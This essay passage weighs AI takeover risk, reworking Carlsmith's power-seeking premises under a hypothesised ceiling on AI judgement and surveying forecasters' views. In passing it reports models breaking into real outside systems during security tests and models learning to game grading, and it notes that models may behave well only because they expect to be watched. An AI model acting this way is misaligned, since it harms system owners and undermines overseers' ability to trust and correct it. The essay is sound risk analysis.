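All these forecasts could be too fast for other reasons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of the length of task AI can complete against figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected length was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Poor judgement might explain part of that gap, but so might messy files, unclear instructions and a lack of training on long jobs.

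### The "Tastularity"

Some people who think about these models call the feedback loop in taste the "Tastularity" and believe that a limit at the human level is very unlikely. They argue that the very best researchers seem to have about ten times the taste of a researcher at the 90th percentile, despite having nearly the same brain size, genes and years of experience. If such small differences matter that much, they reason, a human population trillions of times larger would include people with ten times the taste of today's best researchers.

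An AI system could also have a thousand times the size or experience of a brain, or a very different design, which should allow still larger gains. Evolution has produced only a tiny fraction of possible minds, so it is unlikely to have produced one close to the best.

The tenfold gap at the start of this argument does not match the model's curve, on which the 99.9th-percentile researcher has only about 2.2 times the taste of one at the 90th percentile. Someone with ten times the taste of the 90th-percentile researcher would be 6.7 standard deviations above the median, or about one person in 100 billion. Neither figure rests on much evidence. The survey the modellers used to check the curve's shape had only 12 responses.

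People may also be mistaking success for taste. Suppose a great discovery depends on taste, technical skill, stamina, good colleagues and timing, and that their effects multiply. A researcher with a 60% advantage over a rival in each of the five will achieve more than ten times as much, even though their taste is only 60% better.

The argument can be made without the tenfold gap, using the model's own curve. On that curve, the best person in a population a trillion times larger than a thousand researchers would be almost eight standard deviations above the median, with about eight times the taste of today's best. The weakness is that nobody has observed anyone that far above the median, and extending the curve that far assumes that the ceiling hypothesis is false.

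The 12 responses suggest that taste rises about as steeply near the top of the human range as lower down. If the best researchers were close to a limit, we would expect it to rise less steeply near the top. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because it rests on the impressions of only 12 people.

A stronger reason to doubt very large multiples is that choosing better among the same proposals may bring only limited gains. Claude Opus 5.5, choosing among proposed changes to small programs, captured about 70% of what a perfect judge would gain, so a perfect judge would gain only about 1.4 times as much. If full-scale research is similar, an AI with 12.7 times the median researcher's taste would have to get most of its advantage from thinking of better ideas or learning more from each result.

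Past experiments may not contain all the information an AI needs, just as a falling apple may not provide enough information to deduce general relativity. This is a problem for stronger versions of the argument, which suggest that an AI with enough taste could skip new experiments and infer everything from past ones.

I put more weight on a limit somewhat above the best researchers than on either extreme. A limit at twice the 99.9th-percentile researcher's taste would let AI reach 7.4 times the median, compared with 3.7 or 12.7 times at the extremes.

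### Carlsmith's six premises

Estimates of takeover rarely include a number for judgement, so we have to look for the steps that depend on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out one of the clearest chains of reasoning in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Would a ceiling matter? |
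|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | Slightly, since science and engineering would be enough |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | Slightly |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Yes, in either direction |
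| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Yes, perhaps upwards |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | Yes, mostly downwards |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5.1%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022, but the structure of the calculation is still useful.

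The fifth premise depends most directly on superior strategy. Suppose a ceiling would halve it, from 40% to 20%. The total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. But someone who gives the ceiling hypothesis only a 30% chance should average the two cases:

$$0.3\times 2.6\%+0.7\times 5.1\%\approx 4.4\%$$

The halving is only an illustration, and the effect could be smaller, because AI would keep its advantages in speed, copies and coordination. Here is the total for other choices:

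| Chance that the ceiling hypothesis is true | Fifth premise falls to 30% | Falls to 20% | Falls to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Even if a ceiling made takeover impossible, a 30% chance of a ceiling would remove only 30% of the risk. If a ceiling only halved the risk, the same 30% chance would remove 15% of it, whatever the starting estimate. An estimate of 10% would fall to 8.5%.

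Uncertainty about the premises affects the forecast more than a ceiling on judgement would. If we raise the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points, the total goes from 5.1% to 12%. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise's probability is 40% or 50%.

### Counting the same doubt twice

The calculation above assumes that Carlsmith's 40% was for a world without a ceiling. But a forecaster might choose 40% partly because they already suspect that AI will not be much better than people at strategy. In that case, lowering the 40% to account for a ceiling would count the same doubt twice.

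Suppose the 40% already includes a 30% chance of a ceiling that would halve the probability. Then the figure must be about 47% without a ceiling and 24% with one, because those average to 40% when weighted by the chance of each case. The forecaster's total should stay at 5.1% unless they learn something new about whether there is a ceiling. Proof of a ceiling would lower the total to about 3.0%, and proof that there is none would raise it to 6.0%.

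A forecaster can also count the same doubt in several premises. Someone who doubts that AI will ever have great judgement might halve the chance that anyone builds powerful AI, then the chance that it does serious damage, and then the chance that it takes over. This cuts the total by a factor of eight, to about 0.6%. That is right only if a ceiling on judgement would make each step half as likely even after the earlier steps had happened. It may not, because a system that has already done a trillion dollars of damage is dangerous whether or not it has good judgement.

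Combining models can also count a ceiling on judgement twice. Suppose a forecaster lowers the chance of a fast takeoff because of the ceiling, then lowers the chance of AI takeover because people are more likely to stay in control if takeoff is slow. The forecast already accounts for the ceiling, so they should not lower the chance of takeover again because the AI would be a poor strategist, unless that is a separate effect.

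### How a ceiling could raise the risk

So far the ceiling has only lowered the estimated risk, but it could also make some of the premises more likely. Technical ability without equally good judgement is dangerous in people, and it may be in AI too. A system that can break into almost any network, but is no better than a clever person at predicting what will happen next, could do enormous damage while pursuing a modest goal. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests after discounting evidence that those systems were real.

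In Carlsmith's chain, bad judgement of this kind would raise the probability of the fourth premise. If a ceiling halves the probability of the fifth premise but raises that of the fourth from 65% to 80%, the total is 3.2%, compared with 2.6% if the fourth stays at 65%. Much of the additional damage would fall short of a takeover, so this calculation leaves out some of the harm.

Another concern is that, with a ceiling on judgement, AI may speed up safety research less than the research that makes AI more powerful. Developers can easily check whether a new training method makes a model faster or improves its test scores. It is much harder to check whether a model has good intentions or is only behaving well because it expects to be watched, since this requires judging thin and possibly misleading evidence.

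Suppose AI makes every checkable part of research almost instant. If those parts take up 80% of the time in research on capabilities but only 40% in research on safety, capabilities research becomes five times faster and safety research only 1.7 times faster. People would have less time to solve the safety problems of each new generation of models.

If that raised the probability of Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 60%, then with the change to the fourth, the total would be 4.7%. This is close to the original 5.1%, even though AI would be only half as likely to win a struggle for control.

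However, a ceiling at the level of the best humans would still let AI become as good as the best safety researchers, and a company could then run thousands of copies of it. The danger comes mainly from a period in which AI's judgement lags behind its technical skill, which could happen with or without a ceiling. A ceiling could also make AI easier to supervise, because people have a better chance of catching a bad plan if no system can form plans too subtle for a thoughtful person to follow. I see no good reason to be confident that the probability of the third premise would go up rather than down.

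### What forecasters think now, and why

Current views of the risk differ widely. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

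A ceiling on judgement does little to address the worry that people will hand work over to models that have learned to cheat on tests. A model can learn to cheat without being a brilliant strategist, and the more work people hand over to such models, the less strategy a takeover would need. A ceiling might still help if people resisted, by making it harder for the models to win.

Mowshowitz (2026) is similarly pessimistic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, would probably kill everyone if it happened as soon as METR's findings suggest it could, but that companies could stop or the estimates could be wrong. His argument relies on speed, so a ceiling that slowed the feedback loop would weaken it more than Christiano's.

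An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected much slower progress. The institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic.

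A ceiling at the level of the best humans can't explain those late dates, because a 90th-percentile professional is well below it. The panel must expect other obstacles, or expect AI to take a long time to reach even good human judgement. The dates are also forecasts of ability rather than takeover, so someone could accept 2050 and still think the risk is high once AI has that ability.

The best-known comparison of catastrophe probabilities is the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Forecasters with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult in practice, that an AI would have little reason to try, and that people would notice the danger and respond. Only the last argument depends much on how well AI can plan, so accepting the ceiling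 hypothesis would add little to their case.

The institute later brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either figure. But the groups were much closer on the chance of a wider range of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. So much of their disagreement was about how soon AI could do such harm.

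That makes the superforecasters' record of underestimating AI progress important. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount the sceptics' expectation that dangerous AI is a long way off, but much weaker evidence against their other reasons, since a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right about how hard it is to conquer the world.
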